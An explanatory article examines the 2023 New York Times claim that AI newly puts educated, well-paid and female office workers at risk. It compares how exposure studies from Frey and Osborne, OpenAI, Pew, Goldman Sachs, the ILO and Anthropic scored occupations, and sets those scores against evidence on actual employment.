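# Claire Cain Miller and Courtney Cox's 2023 article on AI and office jobs

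## The August 2023 article and its reception

The New York Times published "In Reversal Because of A.I., Office Jobs Are Now More at Risk," by Claire Cain Miller and Courtney Cox, on August 24, 2023, in The Upshot, its data section. Miller and Cox drew on studies of which work tasks large language models could do, and argued that AI had newly exposed a group of office workers to automation. These workers were better educated and better paid than the people earlier machines had replaced, and more of them were women. This description is based on published accounts of the article, not its text.

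A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can write, summarise, answer questions and produce code. The best known in 2023 were the models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released nine months before the article came out. Office workers spend much of their day writing, summarising and answering questions, so economists began to ask which occupations consist largely of such tasks.

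They measure exposure, the degree to which AI could do, or help with, the tasks that make up a job. Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organisation, defined it as the likelihood that AI may replace or aid the activities workers perform, and did not determine whether anyone would lose a job. An accountant who uses an LLM to finish tax returns in half the time can have the same exposure score as one whose employer no longer needs her.

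These scores usually draw on O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, activities and skills in each occupation. It rates how much of each ability an occupation requires. For manual dexterity, a low level corresponds to screwing in a light bulb and a high level to performing open-heart surgery. O\*NET was not designed to measure how easily a machine could do a job, and using it for purposes like this can give odd results. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) describes earlier attempts to rank occupations by how easily firms could move them abroad. Lawyers and judges came out among the easiest to move, while data entry keyers and telephone operators came out as virtually impossible to move.

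### The pattern before LLMs

Economists who study automation often classify tasks as cognitive or manual, and as routine or non-routine. Routine tasks, such as calculating a payroll or making the same weld all day, follow well-defined procedures that a programmer can write down as rules. In the decades before LLMs, computers and industrial machines took over much of this work. Many of the jobs that shrank were middle-income ones, while employment grew in well-paid work that called for problem-solving and in low-paid service work that called for physical flexibility. Economists call this pattern polarisation.

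Factory workers bore much of the loss. The Dallas Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, describes chronic joblessness among some displaced manufacturing workers and decline in some industrial cities. Meanwhile, computers raised demand for higher-skilled, higher-paid workers in places such as New York, Boston and Silicon Valley.

The same pattern appears over a much longer period. In a podcast by Eberly, Kinder and colleagues (2025), *What jobs will be most affected by AI?*, the economists Dimitris Papanikolaou and Lawrence Schmidt described a study in which they and two co-authors compared the text of patents going back to 1850 with the tasks of different occupations. Over the twentieth century, demand rose most for occupations whose workers had more education, were more likely to be women and, to some extent, earned more. Papanikolaou had expected this in recent decades but was surprised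 to see traces of it in the early 1900s. He also stressed that the results show which jobs did better than others, and very little about employment as a whole.

Miller and Cox's claim depends on the same three traits, so the century-long pattern is a good measure of what they thought was changing. But office work included a large exception to that pattern. Molly Kinder, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, pointed out in the same conversation that secretarial jobs had declined hugely since 1980. In her example of a law firm, computers took over the typing and note-taking that made up a legal secretary's job. Those tasks were only part of the lawyer's job, so the lawyer had more time for the rest. Women held most of the clerical jobs that disappeared, but in the same decades they went to college in large numbers and moved into professional work.

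In the nineteenth century, machines mostly replaced skilled artisans and gave work to people with less skill. Frey and Osborne give the example of a plough, which took two men in an artisan's shop 118 man-hours and 11 operations to make. A mechanised factory split the work into 97 tasks among 52 workers and needed 3.75 man-hours. Machines came to favour educated workers only later, and AI might now reverse that pattern.

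### What Frey and Osborne expected

In perhaps the best-known forecast from before LLMs, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford rated creative and social work among the least likely to be automated. In 2013 they estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 US occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first read the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and marked each one 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.

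To get from 70 occupations to 702, they picked nine O\*NET variables that stood for three things machines found hard. They called these bottlenecks:

- perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, working in cramped spaces)
- creative intelligence (originality, knowledge of the fine arts)
- social intelligence (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others)

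A statistical model then learned how these variables went together with the 70 labels. It gave each occupation a score, *f*, and converted the score into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of zero means even odds, and a higher score means a probability closer to one. Frey and Osborne trained the model on half of the labels and tested it on the other half. It achieved 0.894 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that they labelled consistently but no evidence that they labelled correctly, because the model was tested against their own judgements.

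Occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7 made up 47 percent of US employment, a figure that was widely quoted. Another 19 percent of employment was in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33 percent was in those below 0.3. Most jobs in management, business, finance, education, healthcare, the arts and the media were in the low-risk band, as were engineering and science jobs. Low-risk occupations had average scores of 51 for originality and 22 for manual dexterity, compared with 32 for originality and 36 for manual dexterity in high-risk ones. Wages and education levels fell sharply as the probability of automation rose.

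"Safe" slightly overstates the position of the low-risk group. Frey and Osborne expected a first wave of automation, then a slowdown, then a second wave once engineers had worked out how to give machines creative and social intelligence. They placed most office and administrative support workers in the first wave, alongside drivers and factory workers, rather than in the low-risk group. They rated paralegals as high risk but the lawyers they worked for as low risk. The 2023 Times headline was therefore closer to news for lawyers and managers than for payroll clerks, whose occupation had been on the list of threatened jobs for ten years.

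That autumn, Frey and Osborne revisited their forecast in *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* (2023). They granted that LLMs had made meaningful progress in the areas they had thought hardest for machines, but they still expected these bottlenecks to limit automation. They argued that if a machine can write anyone's love letters, more depends on the first date. An LLM can imitate Shakespeare because his works already exist, but someone who wants to create something new has no clear target to give the machine. A person also still had to prompt the system, choose among its outputs, check the facts and edit the result.

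They declined to replace the 47 percent with a new figure, according to Meyer's (2023) Fortune article, *Generative AI is not yet an automation technology*. They still thought professionals had reason to worry, because generative AI would make many jobs easier to enter and the added competition could push wages down, as Uber had done to taxi drivers. *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets*, an Oxford Martin School news item about their reappraisal, applied the same point to creative professionals.

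The reappraisal's forecast about the technology has aged badly. Frey and Osborne thought LLMs were running short of text to learn from, noted that many people expected progress in computer chips to slow around 2025, and worried about the cost of energy. They considered the widespread automation of creative and social tasks unlikely in the near term without a major breakthrough. Models have improved a lot since 2023 and need much less guidance. The argument about meeting people in person has held up better because it did not depend on how well a machine writes.

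### How much of a reversal it was

Researchers had noticed the change of direction several years before ChatGPT. Michael Webb, then a graduate student at Stanford, measured how much the text of AI patents overlapped with descriptions of job tasks. An occupation scored high if inventors were patenting ways to do its tasks. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020), he found that AI, unlike robots and ordinary software, was directed at high-skilled tasks.

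The press reported the finding before the paper had its final date. Brookings' *What jobs are affected by AI*, a report on the US workforce that came out in November 2019, used Webb's method. The next day Kearns (2019), in *Watch Out Finance, Business, Tech Workers. Artificial Intelligence Is Coming*, wrote in Insurance Journal that white-collar and better-educated occupations were among the most susceptible to AI. The central idea of the 2023 headline was therefore already in print, although the 2019 list also included production workers.

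More recent work supports this. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares six exposure models and finds that scores rise with salary in the four latest. The link is strongest in a model that Felten and colleagues published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It gives a lot of weight to verbal and explanatory abilities, which puts attorneys and educators near the top. The two exceptions are Frey and Osborne's model and a 2018 model by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who matched types of machine learning to tasks and found no relationship with salary.

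Some of the reversal comes from a change in how researchers measure exposure. Frey and Osborne asked whether a machine could do every task in a job, and treated creativity and social skill as obstacles. Felten and colleagues gave high scores to abilities that lawyers and teachers use all day. Two teams could therefore study the same technology in the same year and disagree about whether well-paid people were more exposed. Measurement does not explain all of the reversal, because LLMs can do things that no software could in 2013. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a study by OpenAI researchers and others, found that exposure to LLMs was generally higher in better-paid occupations, contrary to earlier results for machine learning.

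A bigger problem with calling the change a reversal is that it compares outcomes with capabilities. In the old pattern, factory and clerical jobs disappeared and professional jobs multiplied. The new pattern, as of August 2023, was a set of estimates of what LLMs could do. Establishing a reversal would require evidence of how LLMs had affected jobs.

Even with two more years of LLMs to look at, Papanikolaou in 2025 called the AI part of his study its most speculative and framed it as a series of what-ifs. If AI can substitute for many cognitive tasks, especially those that need little experience, then the jobs that gained most over the past century should lose the most ground relative to others. He thought it a reasonable guess that AI would reverse some of the century's trends, but left open whether it would do so fully or only in part. On the evidence of 2023, "reversal" was a fair description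 of who was exposed to AI, but still a prediction about who would lose work.

### Reception

There is little documented response to the article. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative (2023) posted a one-sentence notice dated the day the article appeared, mainly to record that the Times had quoted its co-director, the labour economist David Autor. The notice describes the article as covering both how AI may put office jobs at risk and how it may create new opportunities for workers with less formal education. The headline mentions only the risk.

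Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) listed the article on its news pages, giving only the title, *In Reversal Because of A.I., Office Jobs Are Now More at Risk*. Neither institution assessed or disputed the claim. Academic papers and newsletters may well have cited the article since, but only these two notices can be firmly tied to it.

Many people wrote about AI and professional work that summer, and some could be mistaken for critics of Miller and Cox. On the day their Times article appeared, the economist Dean Baker argued in CEPR's *When AI Assists Workers, It Is Displacing Them* (2023) that a tool that helps lawyers work faster also reduces the number of lawyers needed, but he did not mention the article. Frey and Osborne's essay, published five weeks later, does not mention it either.

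## How exposure studies scored jobs and whom they found exposed

By the time Miller and Cox's article appeared, at least three teams had estimated how exposed American jobs were to the new AI systems. Economists at Goldman Sachs published an estimate in March 2023, and Pew followed in July. Tyna Eloundou and two colleagues at OpenAI, with Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania, dated their revision of *GPTs are GPTs* two days before the article.

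All three teams broke each occupation into smaller pieces of work, judged which pieces AI could do or speed up, and combined those judgments into a score for the occupation. Researchers still use this method. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the example of teachers. AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom, so teachers count as less exposed than workers who could do their whole job remotely. The three teams judged the pieces differently, though, and this affected which workers they rated most exposed.

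### Scoring tasks by the time saved

Eloundou and her co-authors took 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, each of which belongs to one occupation. One task for online merchants, for example, is emailing customers to confirm a completed transaction. For every task they asked whether an LLM would cut the time a person needs by at least half without making the result worse. They treated two results as equally good if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. Each task got one of three labels:

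- E0, no exposure: an LLM saves little or no time, or lowers the quality of the work.
- E1, direct exposure: an LLM alone, used through ChatGPT or something similar, at least halves the time.
- E2, exposure with added software: an LLM alone would not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.

The researchers did some of the labelling themselves and gave the rest to people who had reviewed model output for OpenAI. They also had GPT-4 label every task, and its labels matched the human ones about two-thirds of the time. The main results use the human labels.

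The next step was to combine the labels into a score for each occupation. *GPTs are GPTs* has three such scores. In the formulas, E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks that carry those labels:

α (alpha) = E1

β (beta) = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ (zeta) = E1 + E2

Alpha counts tasks a worker could do with a chatbot alone. Zeta also counts tasks that would become possible with extra software. Beta gives those additional tasks half weight, because building and adopting the software takes further investment.

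Suppose a job consists of ten equally important tasks, with two labeled E1, four E2 and four E0. Alpha is then 0.2, beta is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and zeta is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. With the same labels, the job counts as more than half exposed under zeta but not under alpha or beta.

The choice of score makes just as much difference to the figures for the whole economy. About 3 percent of US workers had at least half of their tasks exposed under alpha, 19 percent under beta and 49 percent under zeta. The headline results use beta, under which 80 percent of workers had at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed. The 3 percent figure is the best guide to how many people could already use ChatGPT to save a lot of time on half of their tasks.

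Better-paid occupations tended to score higher, but there were many exceptions among both poorly paid and well-paid jobs. Eloundou and her co-authors also compared occupations across O\*NET's five "job zones", which group them by the education, experience and training a worker needs. Median pay rises from about $30,000 in zone 1 to just over $80,000 in zone 5, but exposure peaks in zone 4.

| Job zone | Preparation | Example occupations | Workers in occupations with beta above 0.5 |
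|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 3 months | Dishwashers, food preparation workers | 0.0% |
| 2 | 3 to 12 months | Bank tellers, customer service representatives | 6.1% |
| 3 | 1 to 2 years | Electricians, medical assistants | 10.6% |
| 4 | 2 to 4 years | Database administrators, graphic designers | 34.5% |
| 5 | 4 years or more | Pharmacists, lawyers | 26.5% |

Zone 4 jobs typically call for a bachelor's degree and zone 5 jobs for a master's or more, so the most educated workers were not quite the most exposed, possibly because occupations scored higher if they relied on writing and programming and lower if they relied on science and critical thinking. Workers with some college education but no degree also had high exposure, so it was not limited to the highly educated. Jobs that people enter through an apprenticeship were the least exposed, with an average beta of 0.04, compared with 0.42 for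 jobs that need no on-the-job training.

Under the human labels, survey researchers, writers, translators and public relations specialists ranked highest, with beta scores above 0.8. Under GPT-4's labels, mathematicians and blockchain engineers came first, followed by court reporters, proofreaders and correspondence clerks.

Some of the original labels now look doubtful. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a re-estimate of these scores, moves 535 tasks from E1 to no exposure, including flight attendants' announcements about delays and phlebotomists' explanations of how they will take a sample. It also moves a lawyer's presentation of a case to a jury from E2 to no exposure.

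### Ranking jobs by their most important activities

In Pew's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?*, Kochhar (2023) and his colleagues started from much broader pieces of work, 41 activities that O\*NET lists for every occupation, such as "processing information" and "handling and moving objects." They used their own judgement to rate 16 of them as highly exposed to AI, 16 as moderately exposed and nine as barely exposed.

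When they initially disagreed about an activity, they looked at the detailed tasks behind it. "Performing for or working directly with the public" includes dancing and auditioning for roles, but also answering customers' questions and dealing with complaints. They thought AI could do or help with most of these tasks, so they rated the activity as highly exposed. They gave "thinking creatively" the same rating, whereas Frey and Osborne had treated originality as a bottleneck ten years earlier. Coaching, caring for and negotiating with people stayed in the low-exposure group.

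O\*NET rates how important each activity is to an occupation, from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important). For each occupation, Kochhar averaged the ratings within the low, medium and high groups. Mechanical drafters, who prepare working diagrams of machinery, averaged 2.16, 2.88 and 3.28. He then calculated how much of the total came from the high-exposure group:

3.28 / (2.16 + 2.88 + 3.28) = 0.39

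For nannies the balance tips the other way, with an average of 2.36 for high-exposure activities and 3.03 for low-exposure ones.

Kochhar ranked 873 occupations by this share. To find out who held the jobs, he merged them into 485 broader occupations for which the government publishes employment and pay data, and ranked those again. He called the top quarter, about 120 occupations, the "most exposed." He ranked occupations separately by low-exposure activities to identify the "least exposed" quarter.

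Pew found that 19 percent of American workers were in the most exposed jobs in 2022 and 23 percent were in the least exposed. The first figure matches the 19 percent in *GPTs are GPTs* only by coincidence. Eloundou and her co-authors counted workers whose jobs passed a fixed threshold, so their number would rise as LLMs improved. Pew's most exposed group is always a quarter of occupations, however good the technology is, and its 19 percent is the share of workers in those occupations.

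Pew's method is better suited to comparing groups of workers. Among people aged 25 and over, 27 percent of those with a bachelor's degree or more were in the most exposed jobs, compared with 19 percent of those with some college education, 12 percent of those with only a high school diploma and 3 percent of those without a diploma. Women were more likely than men to be in the most exposed jobs (21 percent compared with 17 percent), and Asian (24 percent) and White (20 percent) workers were more likely to be in them than Black (15 percent) and Hispanic (13 percent) workers. The most exposed jobs paid an average of $33 an hour, compared with $20 for the least exposed.

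All three traits in Miller and Cox's description were linked to high exposure here, some much more strongly than others. College graduates were more than twice as likely as high school graduates to be in a highly exposed job, while women were only four percentage points more likely than men.

The pattern does not depend entirely on the Pew team's judgement. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, repeated the analysis with a usage measure, a score based on what people are recorded using AI for, which they took from Anthropic's data on the questions people ask Claude. Exposure for particular activities differed from what Pew had expected, but much of the demographic pattern held, and women still tended to work in more exposed occupations.

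### Estimating how much work AI could replace

*The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs, estimated how much work AI could take over, which is a narrower question than whether it could help. They thought AI could automate 13 of 39 O\*NET activities, and assumed that it could handle these up to level 4 on O\*NET's seven-point difficulty scale. For data analysis, level 4 means working out the interest cost of financing a new building, while level 6 means analysing the cost of medical care in all US hospitals. The economists also assumed that AI could not automate jobs in which people spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical work.

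On these assumptions, AI could do about a quarter of the work in the US economy. The share was highest in office and administrative support, at 46 percent, followed by legal work at 44 percent, compared with 6 percent in construction. When the economists changed their assumptions about how capable AI would become and whether it could help with physical jobs, the national figure ranged from about 15 to 35 percent.

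Their estimate of how many jobs AI would replace was much smaller. They assumed, for illustration, that AI would probably replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the work, and assist them where it could do between 10 and 49 percent. Under this rule, AI was likely to replace 7 percent of US workers and assist 63 percent. The public summary by Goldman Sachs gives the figure of 300 million full-time jobs exposed worldwide but leaves out the 7 percent.

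This estimate ranked clerical work as the most exposed, so it fits the "office jobs" in the Times headline better than it fits the idea that the most exposed workers are highly educated. It also changes how Kinder's law firm example should be read, because legal work was now almost as exposed as secretarial work.

### One group or two

It is tempting to read "educated, well paid and female" as a description of one kind of worker. Pew's pay figures suggest otherwise:

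| Average hourly pay, 2022 | Least exposed jobs | Medium exposure | Most exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | $21 | $31 | $39 |
| Women | $18 | $29 | $28 |
| All workers | $20 | $30 | $33 |

The most exposed jobs paid more than medium-exposure jobs only because the men in them earned more. Men's pay rose steadily with exposure, but women's rose only up to medium exposure, and women in the most exposed jobs earned a dollar less than those in medium-exposure jobs.

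The reason is probably the kind of work that exposed women do. About 14.6 million women worked in the most exposed occupations, and 40 percent of them (5.8 million) were in five that Kochhar describes as largely administrative. The nearly 13 million exposed men were more spread out, with 28 percent in their five most common occupations. Accounting and auditing employed large numbers of both women and men.

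Highly exposed workers also varied in education. People with a bachelor's degree made up 44 percent of the workforce aged 25 and over, and 27 percent of them held highly exposed jobs. Roughly three-fifths of the highly exposed workers in that age range therefore had a bachelor's degree, and about two-fifths did not. Highly exposed workers with a bachelor's degree earned $41 an hour, compared with $27 for those with some college education and $24 for those with only a high school diploma.

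The Times's description is therefore an average of at least two groups. Professionals such as engineers and web developers usually have degrees and good pay, and many are men. Clerical workers are mostly women, often have no degree and earn considerably less. The exposed workforce looked female in large part because of clerical jobs, which computers had threatened for decades, while the risk looked new mainly because professionals were exposed too.

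### How the gap between women and men depends on the index

Later research looked at the two groups in more detail. In May 2025 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour, published a global index with Poland's National Research Institute. According to Rogelberg (2025), in *AI in the workplace is nearly 3 times more likely to take...*, the jobs at highest risk of automation made up 9.6 percent of women's employment in high-income countries and 3.5 percent of men's. The headline's claim that AI is nearly three times more likely to take women's jobs than men's goes too far because, as Rogelberg's article explains, the index does not predict which jobs will disappear.

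The ILO index accounts for how much exposure varies among a job's tasks. A United Nations University summary describes its four levels. Clerical jobs are at the top because AI could do many of their tasks and exposure varies little among those tasks. Financial analysts are one level down, with significant exposure but more variation, and sales representatives are below them. ITPro's *Women are three times more likely to lose jobs to AI* lists data-entry clerks, typists and bookkeeping clerks among the jobs at high risk. In the US, women held at least 93 percent of secretarial and administrative assistant jobs between 2000 and 2019, so any index that scores clerical work highest will show a large gap between the sexes.

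The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead found that men and women face roughly the same exposure overall. In its analysis, science and engineering professionals and chief executives are the most exposed, and women are underrepresented in these jobs. Pew gave chief executives only medium exposure. The OECD agrees with the ILO that clerical jobs are highly exposed, and adds that women without a tertiary education are overrepresented in them. Much of the apparent disagreement about women could come from how researchers rank the exposure of managers and engineers relative to clerks.

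The ILO returned to the subject in a March 2026 research brief. According to its news release, reposted by the website eTrade for all, 29 percent of occupations dominated by women are exposed to generative AI, compared with 16 percent of those dominated by men. For the highest exposure categories, the shares are 16 percent and 3 percent.

Citing the same brief, the news site 7news reports that occupations with a more even mix of men and women had an exposure rate of 28 percent, almost the same as the female-dominated ones. On the broad measure, then, male-dominated work is the unusual group. Much of it is in construction, manufacturing and skilled trades. The more exposed male-dominated jobs are mainly in computing, such as software development.

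The gap extends beyond rich countries. The ILO found women more exposed than men in 88 percent of the countries it analysed, and *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) reports the same for most of 138 countries. Men's exposure exceeds women's by the most in countries where more women work in agriculture and other less exposed occupations.

These results cover only exposure to software. Pew left robots out of its analysis, and Goldman's main estimate assumed that AI could not do physical jobs. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) scores occupations for exposure to robots and finds the highest exposure in those with few women. The correlation between robotics exposure and the share of women in an occupation is −0.55. A male construction worker who looks safe in an LLM study may therefore be exposed to robots.

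Exposure to AI could help or hurt women. In *Pre-AI Sorting, Post-AI Inequality*, Tåg, Heyman and colleagues (2026) used Swedish administrative records from before ChatGPT and found that women were overrepresented in the occupations AI was likely to affect most. Their simulations show that this overrepresentation alone could widen the pay gap between men and women, but they hold much of the economy fixed and do not measure what has happened since.

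*A Gender Lens on Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Cazzaniga, Panton and colleagues, 2025) compared six economies at different income levels. In most of them, a higher share of women than men worked in exposed occupations, which made women both more likely to benefit from AI and more vulnerable to disruption. In jobs where AI was more likely to replace people, the lowest-paid women left the workforce more often.

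## What an exposure score leaves out

Comparisons like these start with someone reading a short description of a piece of work and deciding whether AI could do it. The raters for *GPTs are GPTs* knew LLMs well but mostly did not know which occupations they were rating. They labelled general activities, which can involve different work in different jobs. O\*NET lists "execute sales or other financial transactions" for online merchants, who confirm orders by email, and for casino cashiers, who cash customers' cheques in person. A rater who saw only the activity would give both jobs the same label. Eloundou and her co-authors acknowledged that good labels would have to come from people who do the jobs or know them in depth.

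Human and GPT-4 labels agreed in 65.6 percent of cases under beta and 80.8 percent under alpha. Much of the agreement under alpha could be due to chance, because the human raters and GPT-4 each marked about 15 percent of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters who each picked 15 percent of tasks at random would agree about 75 percent of the time. Disagreements tended to involve meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits before an LLM could help, and decisions and counselling, where rules or custom require human judgement.

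Even with newer models, exposure scores depend on which model assigns them. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three of these models apply the same rubric to the same tasks. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement was as low as 57 percent. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) report that scores differed most between models for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work, and were more stable for purely physical and purely linguistic work.

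Even perfect labels for every task might not describe a job well. Some tasks depend on others, and some of what makes a person good at a job isn't in any list of tasks. Eloundou and her co-authors wrote that if jobs do not really divide into tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated." In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, three MIT researchers tried to account for part of this problem by having seven models split each task into smaller steps and label the task according to whatever took up most of the time. In the resulting index, the score for court reporters falls from 0.96 to 0.21 and the score for general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while the score for paralegals rises from 0.53 to 0.86. The researchers also used newer models, a revised rubric and data on what people use Claude for, so splitting the tasks explains only some of the change.

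The number of exposed workers depends even more on how much credit researchers give to tasks that need software nobody has built yet. This is why Eloundou's estimates of the share of workers with at least half their tasks exposed ran from 3 to 49 percent. The MIT team recalculated the number of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5, varying that credit from none to full. The count rose from 5.5 million to 74.1 million with GPT-4's 2023 labels, and from 8.6 million to 45 million with the team's own index. The team argues that no data can settle how much credit is right, because that is a decision about how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today.

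The ranking by Kochhar at Pew avoids this problem, but it labels the top quarter of occupations "most exposed", and would have done so even if AI had been useless at work. Rankings also vary between indexes. Morgan Frank and others compared a decade of exposure scores and, according to Lund and colleagues, found that the scores were only weakly correlated and that some pointed in opposite directions. No single score predicted well which occupations had a high risk of unemployment, though a combination of several did much better.

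### From time saved to jobs lost

Eloundou and her co-authors did not try to separate AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them. Dean Baker thought the difference was mostly an illusion. In his CEPR article, he reasoned that if AI lets each lawyer produce twice as many briefs and contracts, half as many lawyers can do the same work. He granted that people might sue over things they would once have let go, and that the people they sued would need lawyers too, but he generally expected fewer lawyers.

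Whether he is right depends on how much demand grows. Measuring both quantities relative to their level before AI:

lawyers needed = demand for legal work / output per lawyer

If output per lawyer doubles and demand rises by 40 percent, firms need 70 percent as many lawyers as before (1.4 / 2 = 0.7). If demand also doubles, they need the same number as before.

Demand would have to respond strongly for that to happen. If AI doubled each lawyer's output, clients would have to buy twice as much legal work, even if firms passed on the whole saving by halving their prices. But AI is unlikely to double a lawyer's output, because it does not speed up everything a lawyer does. Suppose a lawyer spends half their time on tasks that AI makes twice as fast, and AI cannot help with the rest. The same work then takes 75 percent of the time, so output per lawyer rises by a third.

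| Share of working time AI speeds up | Output per lawyer | Demand for legal work | Lawyers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +100% | No change | 50% |
| All | +100% | +40% | 70% |
| All | +100% | +100% | 100% |
| Half | +33% | No change | 75% |
| Half | +33% | +40% | 105% |

With the same 40 percent rise in demand, 30 percent of lawyers lose their jobs in one case, while the profession gains a few jobs in the other. Baker's arithmetic is correct, but his general rule needs evidence about demand in each profession, and he did not give any.

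Whether workers lose their jobs when they become more productive can depend on how much demand there is for their work. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, described demand for healthcare, education and computer code as almost limitless, so workers in those fields could become much more productive without losing their jobs. In farming, higher productivity did reduce employment. Agriculture employed about 35 percent of American workers in 1900 and about 1 percent in 2022, although Americans were not eating less. Payroll work is probably closer to farming, because a company that can run its payroll in half the time still has the same number of people to pay.

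### Who does the expert work

Autor's main argument is that AI could let more people do expert work. In his account, computers took over much clerical and factory work and made the judgement of highly educated professionals more valuable. AI could have the opposite effect by guiding people with some relevant training but no elite credentials through tasks that doctors, lawyers, programmers and professors do now. This would improve jobs for workers without degrees and make professional services cheaper.

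AI played no part in his example of such a change, nurse practitioners. They are registered nurses with an extra qualification that lets them diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, work that only doctors could once do. Their number in the US grew from about 81,000 in 2011 to 224,000 in 2022, when their median salary was $125,900. Electronic medical records helped, but the occupation exists because its founders set up training programmes, created a certificate and fought the doctors' lobby over the rules. The extra qualification is a master's degree, so we can learn little from the example about workers who never went to college.

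Autor also drew on experiments with AI tools. In one, professionals who used ChatGPT for writing tasks took 40 percent less time, and the weakest writers using it did about as well as the median writer without it. In another study, new customer service agents with an AI assistant reached in three months a level that normally took ten. But radiologists did not make better diagnoses with AI, because they often ignored it when it was right and followed it when it was wrong. These studies are good evidence that AI can narrow the gap between beginners and experienced workers in the same job, but not that a paralegal can become something close to a lawyer. Autor called his thesis a claim about what is attainable rather than a forecast.

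In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) divide technologies into five kinds by their effect on workers. Tools that let less expert people do expert tasks help the newcomers but expose existing experts to more competition. Even a tool that only makes people faster at their current work has an uncertain effect on pay, because higher output can push prices down. In their view, only technology that creates new tasks, and so a need for new expertise, is unambiguously good for workers.

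Two of the three imaginary tools they describe for aircraft mechanics show how much a tool's design matters. One is so easy to use that "any kid with a screwdriver" can follow its instructions, so airlines no longer have to pay for a mechanic's training. The other helps a trained mechanic find harder faults and fills in the paperwork. Both could halve repair time, and a score based on time saved would be the same for both. Exposure scores also leave out work that does not exist yet. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers were in job specialties that had not existed in 1940.

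Baker, much like Autor, hoped that AI would take some income away from professionals and benefit people with less education. Neither could have used an exposure score to find out whether it would.

### What people use AI for

*Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, from the US research organisation Equitable Growth, calls exposure scores conjecture rather than measurement because researchers cannot yet check them against evidence. Records of how people use AI offer a partial check. In March 2026, Anthropic combined these records with the 2023 ratings in a measure it calls "observed exposure." A task counts only if Eloundou and her co-authors thought an LLM could speed it up and it appears often enough in Claude's work-related traffic. It gets full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if Claude helps a person do it. Anthropic then averages across all the tasks in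 a job, weighting each by the time it takes.

If Claude fully automates a task that takes 40 percent of a worker's time and helps with another that takes 20 percent, observed exposure is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Anthropic found that actual coverage was far below the theoretical scores. LLMs could in principle speed up 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but Claude covered only 33 percent. In office and administrative work, the theoretical score was 90 percent, and actual coverage was again only a fraction of that. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers had 67 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, were in occupations with no coverage.

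Miller and Cox's description of the exposed worker fits these data too. The most exposed quarter of workers earned 47 percent more than workers with no coverage and were 16 percentage points more likely to be women. About 17 percent of the most exposed group had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5 percent of the uncovered group. These differences look larger than they would in a comparison with all other workers, because everyone in the middle is left out.

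Anthropic also checked whether the exposed group had lost work. Using a monthly government survey of households, it compared unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among workers with no coverage. The gap had barely grown since ChatGPT came out, and the increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The method could detect a difference of roughly one percentage point, but it could have missed a smaller one. It would have caught a white-collar recession that doubled the exposed group's unemployment from 3 to 6 percent.

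After ChatGPT's release, people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14 percent lower than in 2022, though the result was barely statistically significant. Some of those who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to study, so they wouldn't be counted as unemployed.

Peter McCrory, who leads Anthropic's economic research, later updated the unemployment comparison with newer government data and reached the same conclusion, according to 新智元's Chinese technology news report *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026). He thought AI was still mostly making workers more productive rather than replacing them, but expected that judgement to hold for only 12 months.

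Data on use have their own bias, because Claude users are not typical workers. Yin and Ogut point out in *Who Uses AI?* (2026) that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4 percent of US employment but 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of business ones. Food preparation workers account for 8.8 percent of the workforce but 0.7 percent of conversations. A high score can therefore mean that AI suits the work, that the platform is popular with people who do it, or both.

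This affects one of Anthropic's main arguments for its measure. Anthropic found that jobs with higher observed exposure had slightly weaker official growth projections, whereas the 2023 scores alone showed no such link. When Yin and Ogut adjusted for the mix of occupations on the platform, the link shrank by 45 percent. They also argue that such data are more useful for finding where AI helps its current users than where it replaces people, since a worker who has lost a job to AI may no longer appear in the data.

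For the Times article, the most important gap between AI's potential and its current use is in clerical work. Brookings notes that several clerical and office administration occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use, though data entry keyers are an exception in Anthropic's data. Employers may have been slow to adopt AI, in which case the jobs will be affected later, or the 2023 scores may have been too high. The MIT re-estimate gives some support to the second explanation, because office and administrative support is among the groups whose scores fall furthest below the 2023 ones. Low use of Claude does not show which explanation is right, particularly if offices use AI built into other software.

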